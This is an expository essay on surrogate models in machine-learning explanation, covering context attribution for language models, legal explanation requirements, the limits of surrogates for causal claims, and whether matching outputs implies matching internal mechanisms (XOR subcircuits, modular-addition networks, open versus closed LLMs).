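Changing one idea in a text is harder than changing a number on a loan form. To find out how much a restaurant review's rating depends on what it says about the food, someone has to rewrite the review to say the food is bad while keeping everything else the same. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained surrogates on pairs of reviews that people had edited in this way.

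The surrogate learns to match the target's output on both the original review and the edited review, but for the edited review it is given only the original and an instruction about what to change. In one version the instruction is an extra input token, and in another the researchers replace part of the surrogate's internal activity. After training, the surrogate can estimate what the target would output if a new review criticized the food, without anyone rewriting that review.

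An ordinary surrogate might fail to separate the effects of praise for the food and praise for the service, because the two tend to appear together in reviews. The edits break that connection, and the resulting estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods. But the surrogate can only predict the effects of the kinds of edit in its training data. If someone has already rewritten the review, it is better to run the target on the new version.

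### Which passage did the answer come from?

When a language model answers a question about a set of documents, context attribution tries to identify which passages the answer depended on. ContextCite (2024) does this with a linear surrogate. It removes random sets of passages, measures how likely the model is to produce the same answer from the rest, and fits a formula with one coefficient per passage. *TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite as a version of LIME that gives every altered copy of the documents the same weight.

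If the surrogate gives no extra weight to copies close to the original input, it describes what happens on average when other passages are missing too. Suppose two passages contain the answer, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.9 if its input includes at least one of them and 0.1 if it includes neither.

| Passages kept | Model's probability | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
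| One of them | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If each passage is present half the time, the best surrogate gives each a coefficient of 0.4. Yet removing either one from the full set changes nothing. The coefficient is useful for finding passages that support the answer, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a user deleted one. The surrogate also estimates a probability of 1.1, which is impossible. (For this reason, it is common to fit the formula to a transformed probability that has no upper limit.)

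*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests of such methods. One removes the passages with the highest scores and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. In this example, removing the top passage would not lower the probability, while removing the top two would lower it by 0.8. The other, called LDS, checks whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different sets of passages.

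In the tests in *TracLLM*, LIME and ContextCite performed worse than the best methods on long contexts. Measuring each passage's effect directly takes one model call for the full text and one more for each passage, so 500 passages need 501 calls. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate all these effects at once, with a mathematical guarantee that holds if the model's behaviour is stable in a certain sense.

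Another approach is to train a separate model to do the attribution. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a surrogate with 181 million parameters, about 71 million of them trained, to attribute the outputs of models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 44 times larger. The surrogate needs only the models' prompts and responses. But matching a model's responses is easier than matching how those responses change when text is deleted, as Chlenski and colleagues found when they compared language models with each other. For an important answer, the user should still delete the passage the surrogate identifies and ask the model again.

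### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Garreau and von Luxburg wrote about LIME in 2020, people still debated whether this created a binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that it does. The case involved a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

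The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because the explanation has to be intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

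A surrogate can help make an explanation easier to understand, but it isn't the procedure the company applied. If an analyst uses one to work out which change would have led to a customer's acceptance, she should confirm the result on the target model before telling the customer.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to list the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the regulation's official commentary, those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A surrogate that uses reminder letters in place of late payments would therefore produce an invalid reason, however closely it matched the scores.

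The commentary gives lenders some choice of method. For example, they may list the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the same refusal. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the decision. It could list "number of late payments" in its notice to E without saying how many would have been acceptable.

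## Can a surrogate reveal causes in the world?

A lender that wants fewer defaults needs to know what causes people to default, not only who is likely to. The analyst's tree splits first on late payments, so the lender might consider texting borrowers before each payment is due. But the tree could look the same whether paying late pushes people towards default, for example through fees, or is only a sign of money trouble that would lead to default anyway. The texts would help in the first case but do little good in the second.

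Researchers often overlook this difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published papers, including the claim that one input is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data were generated.

### Two checks that leave causes out

Oh and Jin describe a chain from the world to the target model to its explanation. One check tests whether the model's predictions are reliable, and another tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Oh and Jin argue that neither tests whether the model works the way the world does, so passing both can't establish a claim about causes.

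DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, highlighted, among other areas, the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on them. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease in the lungs. To do that, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

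Testing at new hospitals exposed that problem, but it wouldn't reveal that a network relies on a feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose radiographers always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the disease and a network that detects the position would then make identical predictions on every available image. Testing at another hospital would distinguish them only if position didn't track disease there.

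An image of a single sick patient positioned the way healthy patients usually are would settle whether a network uses signs of disease or the patient's position. Researchers could make such an image by editing an existing one, or look for a ward that positions all patients the same way. Both approaches require knowledge of the disease or the ward that researchers can't get from the network's test results or its explanation.

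### What if both checks are perfect?

Oh and Jin claim that the gap would remain even with perfect predictions and a perfect explanation. An example adapted from Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, supports them. Suppose a student's grade is exactly 50 + 5 × hours studied, and a teacher uses grades to work out how long each student studied. Her model is

hours = 0.2 × grade − 10.

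Suppose a formula correctly relates every student's grade to their hours of study and is simple enough to be its own explanation. In the formula, 5 more points go with one more hour of study. But if the teacher adds 5 points to a student's grade, the student won't have studied any longer.

The teacher's model fails for grades that she has changed by hand. Oh and Jin also consider a model that agrees with the world on every input and uses no misleading features. They point out that the steps it takes to reach its answers could still differ from those in the world, and that neither check would reveal this.

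How much remains unknown in that case depends on what "every input" includes. If it includes inputs that someone has set by hand, the model correctly predicts how changing an input would affect the outcome. Such predictions are causal claims about the world, and often the ones people need. A doctor who knows how far each dose of a drug lowers blood pressure can choose a dose without knowing whether the drug relaxes the blood vessels or slows the heart. Oh and Jin use "structure" for causal, mechanistic and counterfactual organization alike, but this case shows only that the mechanism can remain unknown. In practice, ordinary tests use cases where nobody set the inputs. To learn whether a model is right about changed inputs, researchers need experiments, or assumptions that can take their place.

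Oh and Jin add that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a belief about structure because a scientist could have both and still be wrong. Taken literally, this would rule out most evidence. A medical test that is right 99% of the time justifies a diagnosis, even though a few healthy people get the same result. Their argument also needs the premise, which they take from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that machine learning models ordinarily track things in the world through structure unlike the world's own. If that's true, a good test record is little evidence that a model's structure matches the world's.

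Researchers can also build causal assumptions into a model from the start. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), ordinary models gave a lot of weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the outcome but was correlated with size. These models did well on test data but poorly on what-if questions. Models trained to follow a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, left personnel out. The graph already specified which variables matter, so, as Oh and Jin would say, nobody learned that from the explanation. If the graph is right, though, the data can still show how large the effects are.

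### An input that only cancels noise

A faithful surrogate can give a large weight to an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a warehouse predicts the weight s of the goods in a crate from two measurements. The first, a, is the weight of the full crate, and the second, b, is the weight of the same crate when empty. If the crate weighs n, then

a = s + n and b = n.

Suppose also that s and n are independent, so heavy goods are no more likely than light ones to be in a heavy crate. The best model is a − b, which equals s exactly, so b has a coefficient of −1 in a faithful linear surrogate. Someone who reads this as a fact about the goods would wrongly conclude that heavier crates contain lighter goods.

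Statisticians call b a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes the same pair of inputs using different letters. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need to use a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease.

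The usual tests would confirm that b matters. If s and n have the same variance, the best prediction from a alone has an R² of 0.5 against the true weights, and adding b raises it to 1. Shuffling b among the crates lowers the model's R² to −1, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give importance to suppressors, including LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots. They note that this passes tests of faithfulness, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

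These results are correct as descriptions of the models. The lender's network did not use reminder letters, although they were strongly associated with its scores, and the warehouse's model relies on an input that has no association with the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome. In this example, one method that does so is to measure the covariance between each input and the model's output. If s and n each have a variance of 1, the covariance is 1 for a and 0 for b. The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses this method to interpret models that predict behavior from brain connections.

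But a warehouse that dropped b because of its zero would get much worse predictions. The method would also give a high value to the reminder letters, which the lender's network doesn't use, and to the grade in the teacher's model, which has no effect on hours studied. It corrects a misreading about association but doesn't identify causes.

### When does a partial dependence plot show a causal effect?

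Under some conditions, a model can show the size of a causal effect. To draw a partial dependence plot, an analyst sets one input x to the same value for every case, leaves the other inputs C as recorded, and averages the model's outputs. She then repeats this for other values of x. In symbols, if g is the model,

PD(x) = average over C of g(x, C).

For a surrogate with one coefficient per input, the plot is a straight line and its slope is the coefficient.

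Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same as a formula that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects without an experiment. The plot shows the average effect on the outcome of setting x to each value if three conditions hold:

- The model is accurate, meaning that g(x, C) is close to the true average outcome for each combination of inputs.
- None of the other inputs is an effect of x.
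- The other inputs block every "back-door path", which is a chain of causal links that connects x to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into x. Roughly, they account for every common cause of x and the outcome.

The lender can check accuracy against its repayment records. The other two conditions are about how the world works, and a high R² is not evidence that they hold.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether automatic payments prevent defaults. Half of the borrowers have a steady job, and those borrowers are more likely to pay automatically.

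| | Steady job | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Pays automatically | 80 borrowers, 5% default | 20 borrowers, 35% default |
| Pays by hand | 20 borrowers, 10% default | 80 borrowers, 40% default |

Suppose a steady job is the only common cause of automatic payment and repayment, and automatic payment lowers the risk of default by 5 percentage points for people with and without steady jobs. If the model has employment as an input, the plot shows an average risk of 20% for automatic payment and 25% for payment by hand, which gives the correct effect of 5 points.

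If nobody recorded employment, the best model assigns a risk of 11% to everyone who pays automatically and 34% to everyone else. The plot now shows an effect of 23 points. The model is as accurate as its inputs allow, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity would show the same 23 points.

Adding inputs can also hide an effect. Suppose automatic payments prevent defaults only by preventing late payments. If the number of late payments is also an input, the plot holds it fixed and shows no effect, because it shows only the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through other inputs.

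In data on 506 areas around Boston, Zhao and Hastie found that distance from the main employment centers had direct and total effects on house prices with opposite signs. Prices tended to be higher further from the centers, but with the other inputs held fixed, a random forest's predictions fell with distance, mainly very close to the city. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay more to live near the center, but that other features of city districts, such as crime, lower prices there.

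The warehouse's model also fails the second condition, because a heavier crate (b) raises the weight of the full crate (a). The partial dependence plot for b slopes down, which is correct for someone who changes only the number b on a form. But if a worker moves the goods to a crate that weighs 1 kg more, both a and b rise by 1 and the model's output stays the same. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes plots that let the other inputs respond in this way, but the analyst has to supply a causal model of how they respond.

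Even a correct total effect can depend on what people currently do. Zhao and Hastie recount a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. They died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate under that policy, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would put them in danger.

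### Stand-ins for hidden variables

A lender can't measure job security directly, but it might ask borrowers to describe their work on a form. Suppose the form correctly shows whether someone has a steady job in 80% of cases, regardless of how they pay and whether they default. If the model uses the form in place of the borrower's true situation, the plot shows an effect of about 18 points, which is a little better than 23 but still far from the true 5.

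McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that scientists are usually in this situation, because they rarely observe the causes they care about. He calls the answer to a causal question "identified" if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives that same answer. If two mechanisms would produce identical data but imply different answers, more data of the same kind can't show which answer is right. He proves that any rule for choosing an answer from such data is wrong at least half the time under one of the two mechanisms.

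In the 19th century, many people believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells and stagnant water did predict disease, and sanitation often improved health. But germs could also explain these facts, because they spread through the same sewage and water. Scientists settled the question with new kinds of evidence, such as laboratory cultures, inoculation experiments and comparisons between water sources. A more accurate model of where disease occurred wouldn't have settled it.

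McCormick also simulated Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, the offspring were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that makes each offspring round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents. Their predictions differ for a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant. Mendel's theory predicts 25% of each type, while the other rule still predicts 56% round and yellow.

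In one part of the simulation, McCormick trained 60 neural networks only on crosses between hybrids and tested them on the other cross. The most accurate ones gave round and yellow a probability of nearly half on average. When he trained networks on several kinds of cross, with labels, the most accurate gave each type between 24% and 26%. Their predictions also varied less from network to network, with an average spread of 0.029 instead of 0.095. This improvement is unsurprising because their training data included the kind of cross he tested, but it illustrates his point that researchers need data for which the competing theories make different predictions.

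Researchers can sometimes measure an effect despite hidden variables. McCormick describes a method that uses two stand-ins for the same hidden cause. It works if they are informative enough and related to the other variables in the right way. Another method compares several environments, on the assumption that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes is the same in all of them. No surrogate can supply the assumptions that these methods require. McCormick asks researchers to state such assumptions and to name at least one observation that would refute the proposed mechanism.

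### Emulators and nature

An engineer studying a simulation sets the inputs herself, so no hidden cause can affect both an input and the output. If she also varies the inputs independently, a partial dependence plot of her emulator estimates each input's causal effect on the simulation's output, apart from the emulator's errors.

The simulation may be a theory about causes. *when thinking about causal inference mechanistic or process models are important* (2025) points out that scientists' mechanistic models imply that doing X will make Y happen. For example, a model of how a drug moves through the body predicts the effect of raising the drug's concentration in one place. But the theory can be wrong, and an emulator fitted only to the simulation's outputs can't reveal that.

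Suppose a simulation of falling balls leaves out air resistance. An emulator would correctly show that a ball's mass has no effect on how long it takes to fall in the simulation. In a real drop from 20 meters, a steel ball takes about 2 seconds and a table tennis ball about 3. An engineer could find this error by dropping two real balls, but not by running the simulation more times.

Experiments that have confirmed a simulation's equations under similar conditions give engineers good reason to expect the emulator's results to hold in reality. Agreement with a few past measurements is weaker evidence. Someone could make the simulation match the table tennis ball's fall from 20 meters by setting gravity too low, but its results for other heights would then be wrong.

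### From hypothesis to cause

Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how something in the world might work, but they distinguish this from showing how it actually works. Even a suggestion needs outside support before it deserves attention, such as an existing theory that makes it plausible or a practical way to test it. Otherwise it may describe only a quirk of the training data.

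Many suggested relationships fail even a test of association. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model list unexpected relationships in models of stroke outcomes. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs.

Zhao and Hastie likewise use partial dependence plots to suggest hypotheses, to be tested with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study. In the Boston data, their plots suggest that air pollution hardly affects house prices until it reaches a certain level, at which prices drop sharply. The economists who first analyzed the data had assumed a smooth effect. Pollution could be causing the sharp drop, or the cause could be something else about the more polluted areas. Zhao and Hastie say that further investigation is needed to find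 out.

The lender can test its idea about late payments more directly by texting a random half of its borrowers and comparing default rates. With 5,000 borrowers in each half and about 20% defaulting, chance would produce a difference of more than 1.6 percentage points only about one time in 20. The trial would measure the texts' effect on defaults even if they worked in some way other than preventing late payments.

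## If a surrogate gives the same outputs, does it work the same way inside?

The lender may also want to know how its network calculates a score. A surrogate that matches the network's outputs provides little evidence of this, because very different calculations can give the same outputs.

### One rule, three programs

Suppose the lender's application form has a box to tick for joint loans and a space for a second signature. A form with only one of the two is incomplete, and the lender wants a program that flags such forms. Let a be 1 if the box is ticked and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the second signature is there and 0 if not. The program should output 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule is known as XOR.

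Program P calculates max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) and adds them. Program Q calculates a + b and max(0, a + b − 1), and subtracts twice the second number from the first.

| Form | P's two steps | P's output | Q's two steps | Q's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Tick only | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Signature only | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

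P and Q give the same output for every form. But P has one step that detects a missing signature and another that detects a missing tick, while Q's steps have the same values for both mistakes. If we studied P as a surrogate for Q, we would wrongly conclude that Q distinguishes the two mistakes while computing its answer.

An unusual input reveals the difference between P and Q. If we enter 0.5 for both a and b, P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. Program R doubles max(0, a − b) and then adds b − a. It gives the same output as P for every pair of numbers, so no input can distinguish them, but changing an internal value can. For a form with only the tick, P and R both output 1. If we set max(0, a − b) to 0 by hand, P's output falls to 0 and R's falls to −1.

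### Trying every subcircuit

Neural networks can learn XOR too, and small ones have so few parts that researchers can test every candidate explanation. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* (2026) belongs to a series of posts, "Which Circuit is it?", that does this for networks with two small hidden layers. Each candidate is a subcircuit, which is the network with some of its neurons and connections deleted. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep.

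Several sets of neurons could produce the right answer for all four inputs, and each set could do so with more than one pattern of connections. Choosing the simplest subcircuit didn't narrow them down to one, because some had the same number of connections but were wired differently.

When the experimenters then added random noise to the inputs, all the subcircuits began to disagree with the full network, but this didn't clearly distinguish the two best, numbered 34 and 44. Inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), didn't distinguish them either. Training on noisy examples had taught the full network to give roughly the right answer for a wide range of inputs, and both subcircuits matched its outputs fairly closely.

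A network trained almost without noise had learned little about inputs other than the original four. Its subcircuits differed more from each other, but different tests ranked them differently. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 under noise but worse on inputs outside the usual range. Some subcircuits even gave better answers than the full network under noise, which means they didn't imitate it accurately.

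*Poking and Editing the Circuits* returns to numbers 34 and 44 and changes the values of individual neurons. If a subcircuit works the same way as the network, changing a neuron they share should affect both outputs equally. Changing a neuron the subcircuit leaves out should hardly affect the network's output.

| Neurons changed | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by network and subcircuit | 34 matched the network slightly better than 44 | most subcircuits passed |
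| Only in the full network | 34 and 44 both passed | every subcircuit failed |

Number 34 does better, but the post leaves the question open. The experimenters learned little from extreme values of the shared neurons, probably because these neurons' outputs level off when their inputs are large. The failures in the last cell show that the neurons left out can affect the answer, but not that they matter in normal use, because the network may never produce such extreme values itself.

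Even if only one subcircuit had survived, people could have described it in more than one way. Suppose a neuron has a low value when both inputs are 1 and a high value otherwise. It computes "not both" if high stands for "true", and "both" if low does. Two researchers could therefore draw different logic diagrams of the same neurons and both be right.

### Adding on a clock

Networks that learn the same task can also differ from each other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks used a 59-hour clock. They learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, or on several circles with the numbers in different orders. They then seemed to combine the points in one of two ways.

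The Clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, giving the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 again. This method can't distinguish the sums of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

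The final answers don't show which algorithm a network uses, but the scores behind them can. A network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. With one circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The right answer always gets a score of 1 from the Clock formula. Its score from the Pizza formula depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock it is 1 for 2 + 2 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3.

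One of the networks had a fixed attention step, so it could not adjust how much weight to give each number. When Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles one at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so even a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit quite well. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the score responds to small changes in each input. In this network the two responses were nearly identical (99% similarity), as expected for the Pizza algorithm. In a standard network with adjustable attention, the similarity was only 33%.

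In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both algorithms are versions of the same one, an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks with no attention. They also prove that the number of groups needed to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

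The difference between Clock and Pizza has been compared to the difference between two computer programs that follow the same search procedure but store their data differently. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) goes further. It studies all the neurons behind each representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and concludes that networks with fixed and adjustable attention use equivalent representations and the same algorithm.

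Part of this dispute is about how much detail a description of a mechanism should include. The shared description may be enough to explain why the networks need several circles, but predicting what happens after changing a particular neuron requires the details. Anyone who claims that a surrogate works the same way as its target therefore needs to specify which differences don't count.

### Can an open language model explain a closed one?

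Researchers often study the internals of open language models and hope that their findings carry over to closed ones. Chlenski and colleagues found that 11 models agreed much better on answers (a median r², or squared correlation, of 0.72) than on the effects of deleting a sentence (0.45). They also examined the internals of five open models.

These models attended to the same parts of the prompt, with a median r² of 0.90 between pairs of models' attention. But one model's attention to a sentence hardly predicted how deleting that sentence would change another model's answer (median r² of 0.002).

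Part of that gap comes from how they measured it. Attention is never negative, but deleting a sentence can push the answer towards either "true" or "false". Suppose a model pays equal attention to two sentences, and deleting one has the opposite effect of deleting the other. Attention picks out both sentences that matter, but its correlation with the effects is zero. The result shows that attention doesn't indicate which way a sentence pushes the answer, but it is weaker evidence that attention misses the important sentences.

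Another comparison shows more clearly where the models differ. A model's preference for one answer over the other depends on how far its final internal state, a long list of numbers, points in a particular direction v. If deleting a sentence shifts that state by Δz, then

effect of the deletion = length of Δz × length of v × cos(angle between Δz and v).

The length of the shift correlated strongly between models (median r² 0.84), but its angle to v correlated only weakly (0.20). A deletion that disturbs one model a lot usually disturbs another a lot too, but it may shift their answers in different directions.

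The results for different groups of questions don't support the simple rule that models give the same answers for different reasons.

| Questions | Median r², answers | Median r², deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "true", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

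On questions that both models get right, they agree more on the effects of deletions than on how strongly they favour the answer, which reverses the pattern over the whole set. The gap between "true" and "false" questions raises agreement on answers over the whole set, but not agreement on deletion effects, because each effect compares two versions of the same question. Using only the questions both models get right also narrows the range of preferences, which tends to lower r². Chlenski and colleagues therefore treat the reversal as a useful diagnostic to report alongside the overall figures.

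An open model can also be a better guide on some prompts than its average accuracy suggests. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. They sorted the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer. In the top third, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. A researcher can do this sorting with Qwen alone, so she can tell in advance when to trust it more. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify those cases.

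When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² for the effects fell to 0.17, while agreement on answers stayed at 0.72. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, because users of those models can't see the probabilities behind an answer, so outsiders can't run this test on them.

### Explanations borrowed from cheaper models

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a much more encouraging figure. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on a small, cheap model and used the resulting explanations for an expensive one. These explanations had over 90% fidelity, and the approach cut the cost by up to 88%. With 1,000 altered copies per text, using the methods directly on GPT-4o to explain its answers to 50 questions would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100.

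That 90% is relative to the fidelity of an explanation made from the expensive model itself. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 judged whether sentences were positive or negative. LIME explanations made from this version predicted 90.5% of its verdicts on altered copies of the sentences, and explanations made from the 7-billion-parameter version predicted 87.6% of those same verdicts. The smaller version's explanations therefore had 97% of the fidelity of the larger version's.

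Liu and colleagues also screen each cheap model on up to 50 texts per task, and accept it only if its explanations reach 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own, with 99% confidence. They then use its explanation for a text only when both models give the same answer to that text. The fidelity of over 90% is therefore partly a result of the screening. The main finding is that every expensive model they tested had at least one cheap model that passed.

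Their measure is also easier to satisfy than that of Chlenski and colleagues, because it counts only whether the explanation predicts the right verdict. Suppose a review has two sentences, and a model gives it a score of 6, where anything above 0 means "positive". In the expensive model, deleting the first sentence lowers the score by 3 and deleting the second lowers it by 1. In the cheap model, these effects are reversed. Every altered copy still scores at least 2 in both models, so the explanation taken from the cheap model predicts every verdict correctly but identifies the wrong sentence as more important.

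A high score can mean little. LIME explanations of the smallest model tested, which has half a billion parameters, predicted that model's own answers on altered sentences 98.8% of the time, but predicted GPT-4o's only 26.4% of the time. The small model probably gave nearly every sentence the same answer, which would make it very easy to predict and useless as a guide to GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether borrowed explanations are useful in practice, which doesn't depend on either measure of fidelity. They gave GPT-4o prompts containing worked examples, and removed the least important examples for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. On chemistry questions, they could remove 49.2% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 41.0% using borrowed ones, and 29.0% by random deletion. In another test, they planted harmful examples that lowered GPT-4o's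 accuracy at judging sentences to under 80%. Using GPT-4o's own explanations to choose which examples to remove raised accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 94.0% using borrowed ones and 87.1% by random deletion.

Both tests use the surrogate to choose which examples to remove, then use GPT-4o's performance to check whether the choice was good. The surrogate's explanation can be very useful for this even if the two models reach their answers by different steps.

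### What carries over from small models to large ones

Developers can also use small models in place of large ones to choose training data. Training a large model on each dataset would be too expensive, so they train small models instead and assume the results will carry over to the large model.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small language models can predict how the choice of training data affects large ones. They trained models of various sizes on ten datasets and measured each model's prediction error on six tests. Datasets that gave lower error in models with 57 million parameters generally also did so in models with 760 million, although training the small models took 175 times less computation. A small model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a surrogate. On two tests of common sense, the results of small models that did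 no better than random guessing still predicted how the choice of data would affect the large ones.

The exceptions were mostly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted the large models' results well on the other four tests but less well on these two. Results on individual questions also carried over less reliably for SQuAD than for a common-sense test.

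Khaddaj and colleagues used small image classifiers to estimate how much each training image affects a large classifier's predictions. They tested how well the estimates predicted the large classifier's errors after training it on random subsets of the images, where a score of 1 means the estimates ranked the errors perfectly. Estimates from the large classifier scored 0.21, and those from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19. The smaller classifiers' estimates were almost as good as the large one's, but neither set was accurate.

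Developers choosing data for models of this size can use these results without knowing whether the models work alike inside. But the largest language model had only 760 million parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

### Assuming an internal structure

Building a surrogate from the target's intermediate states can bring it closer to the target's mechanism. *Latent Debate* (Chen et al.) does this for a language model's true-or-false verdicts.

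They take the model's internal state at each of the last few words of the prompt, in every layer except the final one. They then apply the step that the model normally uses only at the end to choose its next word, which converts each state into a leaning towards "true" or "false". After they weight the leanings by word, each is a number between −1 for "false" and 1 for "true".

The surrogate then treats these leanings as arguments in a debate. It links them from left to right within each layer, and links the last one in each layer to the last one in the layer above. If τ is an argument's own leaning and E is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments that feed into it, its final strength is

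tanh(E) + τ × (1 − tanh|E|).

For example, an argument with a leaning of 0.5 that follows one with a strength of −0.8 ends up at about −0.5, so it now supports the opposite side. The sign of the last argument in the highest included layer determines the verdict.

For Llama 2 13B, the surrogate's verdict matched the model's on 96.6% of statements, compared with 90.0% for a simple average of the leanings. For Mistral 7B, the surrogate matched on 92.4%, barely more than the 92.3% for a majority vote. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate isn't significantly more faithful than simpler methods, such as reading the verdict from a single internal state.

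The surrogate's links are an assumption, and they don't follow the model's own connections. In the language model, each state is computed from states in the layer below, not from its neighbours in the same layer. The model also carries the state at every word up to the next layer, whereas the surrogate does this only for the last word. When Chen and colleagues made the surrogate more like the model in this respect, by adding upward links for every word, its agreement with Llama 3.1 8B's outputs fell from 84.3% to 58.6%.

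They also tried converting states into leanings with a different method, trained to align the intermediate layers with the final one. Average agreement with the model's verdicts on three datasets rose from 86.6% to 93.2%. But their score for using the debates to detect false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The new method apparently lost information that the intermediate states had contained.

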